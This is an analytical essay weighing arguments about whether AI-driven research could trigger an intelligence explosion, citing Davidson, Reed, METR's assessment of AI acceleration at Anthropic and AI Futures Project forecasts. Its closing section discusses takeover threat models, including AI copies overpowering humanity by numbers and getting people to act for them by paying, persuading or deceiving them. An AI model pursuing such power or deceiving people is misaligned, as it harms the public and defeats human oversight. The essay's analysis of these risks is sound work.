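The **human-quality ceiling** would also slow progress. Developers can now improve their data by paying bankers or programmers to demonstrate their work. Once models are better than the best people, nobody can supply better demonstrations, so AI would have to create them by thinking for a long time about each one. Davidson expects this to be harder but possible, partly because setting a difficult problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it.

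Davidson argues that delays like these lengthen every step without changing whether each step is quicker than the last. In the toy model, if every doubling took 50% longer, the series would take 12 months instead of 8 and would still be an explosion. He would be surprised if the data bottlenecks made a real explosion take more than twice as long.

This acceleration depends on the delays shrinking along with everything else. If each doubling also had to wait a month for something outside the company's control, such as customers trying out the new model, no doubling could take less than a month and progress would stop accelerating. It would still be extremely fast, since 12 doublings a year is a 4,096-fold improvement. To show that progress would be gradual, a critic therefore needs to find delays that are long as well as fixed.

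Davidson concedes that a different bottleneck could very plausibly prevent an explosion. Some improvements to algorithms help only when developers also train larger models on more data. If software progress would be half as fast without that growth, r would also halve, for example from 1.4 to 0.7. He classes this as a shortage of computing power, and it has nothing to do with tacit knowledge.

Davidson is also less confident about the period before the explosion. Developers have plenty of data on programming but much less on research taste, and he thinks this could significantly delay the first AI that matches human AI researchers. He therefore partly agrees with the acquisition objection as critics usually state it.

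### Learning everyone else's job

An AI that became brilliant at AI research inside a data centre might still know very little about running a payment system, but Davidson expects it to learn thousands of other jobs quickly. A trained model usually does badly at tasks unlike those in its training, but a learning method often works well in new fields. For example, AlphaZero used the same method to master both chess and Go, although a network trained on one can't play the other. If AI researchers invented a method that needed as few examples as a person does, it would probably work for accountancy or plumbing.

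The examples would still have to come from people. Davidson imagines 1,000 people in each job recording their screens and wearing head cameras for four months, which would produce over 300 years of experience. For skills that only one person has, the AI would have to follow that person around like an apprentice. He is more worried that companies will refuse to share what makes them special. But an AI company could offer to train a model that only one firm could use, and firms that refused might lose out to competitors that accepted. He guesses that AI would learn most of the work in competitive industries within about a year of the explosion.

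Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that this gets the order wrong, because AI would need slow contact with the world to become generally superintelligent in the first place. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Nobody, human or AI, gets good at most things without practising them.
2. For most jobs, AI companies have writing about the work and no record of people doing it.
3. Better learning methods get more out of each example, but they get nothing out of examples that don't exist.
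4. Simulations can't fill the gap, because an AI that doesn't yet understand a job can't tell whether its simulation is realistic.
5. So the data has to come from using AI throughout the economy, which takes time.

Programming is the main exception, since the code on the internet is the work itself. For other jobs, Reed compares current training to teaching AlphaZero chess with commentary instead of games. He also takes from Hayek the point that some information doesn't exist until people act. For example, nobody knows what customers will pay for a new product until it is on sale. He concludes that an AI that improved itself in isolation would get better at its own tests but not much better at anything else. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

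Reed considers the reply that AI could first invent a superb method of learning and then learn everything else on the job. He doubts that AI researchers could tell which method was best without a varied set of real problems to test the candidates on. Davidson answers that they could develop a method on some digital tasks and test it on very different ones, such as World of Warcraft or the computer systems of a government department. He also points out that evolution shaped human learning for life on the savannah, and people later used it for physics.

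Davidson's answer about learning methods is convincing, but Reed has a good point about how long some feedback takes. If 1,000 engineers at different banks recorded their work for four months, the recordings would probably include many payment failures. But they wouldn't include any result that took five months to appear, however many engineers took part. The delay would matter most in jobs such as setting a company's strategy, where people find out years later whether they chose well.

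Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan think that how quickly people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than AI's abilities will. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they give the example of medicine, where AI may find new drugs quickly but clinical trials take years. Two of them made the general case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, where they compared AI to electricity and the internet.

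They also ask whether the slow part could be sped up, either by regulators making trials faster or by computer simulations replacing some of the testing. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. Their main doubt is about a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and they cite the experiment in which reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers. If the chasm keeps growing, copies won't be able to speed up the open-ended part of research, and faster progress on benchmarks would reveal little about how fast research as a whole could go.

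### Research taste and the speed-up at Anthropic

The researcher Nathan Lambert made a similar objection to the AI 2027 scenario in 2025. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, he argues that AI research depends on poking around in data, building intuitions and sometimes betting a large training run on a hunch. He describes finding that a small set of artificial examples about following instructions also made a model better at maths, which nobody had aimed for. He predicts that AI will make a lot of progress, but with no "obvious acceleration".

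A reader replied that AI 2027 already allows for most of this. In the scenario, AIs that can do all the programming make research only about 5 times as fast. To make it 25 times as fast, they also have to match the best human researchers in everything else, including taste. The reader thought even 5 times was too high and expected about 3.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, has since built a model with separate stages for automating programming and automating research taste. Better taste speeds up progress because the company learns more from each experiment, which partly makes up for a shortage of chips. A thousand more copies with poor taste would mostly produce ideas for experiments that the company lacks the chips to run.

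In November 2026, METR published evidence about how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks there, looking at internal data and interviewing staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the reason.

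Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. If AI's share of the speed-up is about 1.7-fold, which is the AI Futures Project's reading of METR's report, the research equation gives an exponent of:

ln 1.7 ÷ ln 12 ≈ 0.21

This exponent is within the range implied by the five researchers' guesses, and it means 900-fold labour would make progress about 4 times as fast. But the agreement may be a coincidence, because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. The developers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. If Anthropic's staff were only 3 times as productive, the exponent would be 0.48, and 900-fold labour would make progress about 27 times as fast. The figure of 12 also describes a recent model, while the faster progress covers a whole year in which staff mostly used weaker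 ones.

The speed-up is evidence against Lambert's prediction, but not against his description of research. People still direct the work at Anthropic and use the models mainly as assistants, so the company may be combining its researchers' taste with the work the models do. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR had concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

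Outsiders can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR saw no significant bottlenecks to further acceleration. But Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that Anthropic also removed METR's analysis of the bottlenecks. Readers therefore can't tell whether METR looked for missing tacit knowledge. McCandlish said that publishing the details would have shown competitors how to speed up too. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports a worry that METR may not be a fully independent check because it depends on Anthropic's cooperation.

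METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July. METR agreed with Anthropic that those models posed little risk of catastrophe.

The assessment greatly changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. AI roughly reaches that level when a company would choose its AIs alone over a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

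They used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the trend in Anthropic's automation of research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending the trend in staff's reported productivity | Mid-2028 |

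The first result is the earliest partly because the full model includes AI's effect on its own development, and partly because most of the matching runs assume that AI already has fairly good taste. In the middle case, AI had the taste of a median researcher by September 2026. Lifland and colleagues inferred this from the speed of progress rather than measuring it directly, so citing it as evidence that models have acquired tacit expertise would be circular. TasteVal is better evidence for that.

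These forecasts have changed often. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Four months later, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported only slightly earlier dates. Even their most aggressive forecast then gave less than a 4% chance that AI progress would be 1.7 times as fast by November. To their credit, they say so, but a model whose November forecast was so far off may be wrong again about 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz, who is also very worried, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

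The definition of a superhuman researcher compares a company's whole AI workforce with a human team, so the AIs could meet it through speed and numbers while still lacking some skill that every good human researcher has. A company might then make very fast progress even if the acquisition objection is partly right. The forecast for AI that beats experts at nearly everything is much more vulnerable to this objection, because numbers can't make up for a missing skill in that case. The short gap between the two milestones leaves little time for the slow contact that Reed thinks necessary.

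### Threats that depend on numbers

Karnofsky's argument that human-level AIs could overpower humanity by numbers alone depends on there being many copies that have the right skills and can act together. The transfer objection doesn't affect this argument, because exact copies have whatever dangerous skills the first model has.

If the acquisition objection is right, the threat won't arrive until a model has learned the skills the copies would need. How long that takes depends on the plan. Hacking gives quick feedback that a computer can check, so models can practise it millions of times. But learning to run an army or a government would probably take years by Reed's argument, because the feedback is slow. Some threats need both fast progress and new skills. Mother Jones quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who expects AIs that emerge from a feedback loop of self-improvement to be able to "very quickly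 develop novel weapons". Reed would reply that the AIs would first have to build and test the weapons. On Davidson's view, gathering the necessary data might take months.

The location objection reduces the number of effective workers. If copies in unfamiliar workplaces each did only a tenth of an expert's work, Amodei's country of 50 million geniuses would still do the work of 5 million. Growth in available computing power would make up the loss in about 20 months if it were fourfold a year, or about 30 months if it were 2.5-fold. But more copies can't always make up the loss, because copies that misunderstand how a power station works are likely to misunderstand it in the same way.

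A few tasks may limit the copies permanently, because they require a human body, a legal signature or the trust of someone who will deal only with a person they know. More copies wouldn't remove that limit, though they might get people to do those tasks by paying, persuading or deceiving them. The copies would then depend on people who could refuse or warn others, and a plan that needed thousands of such people would be much harder to keep secret than one that needed five.
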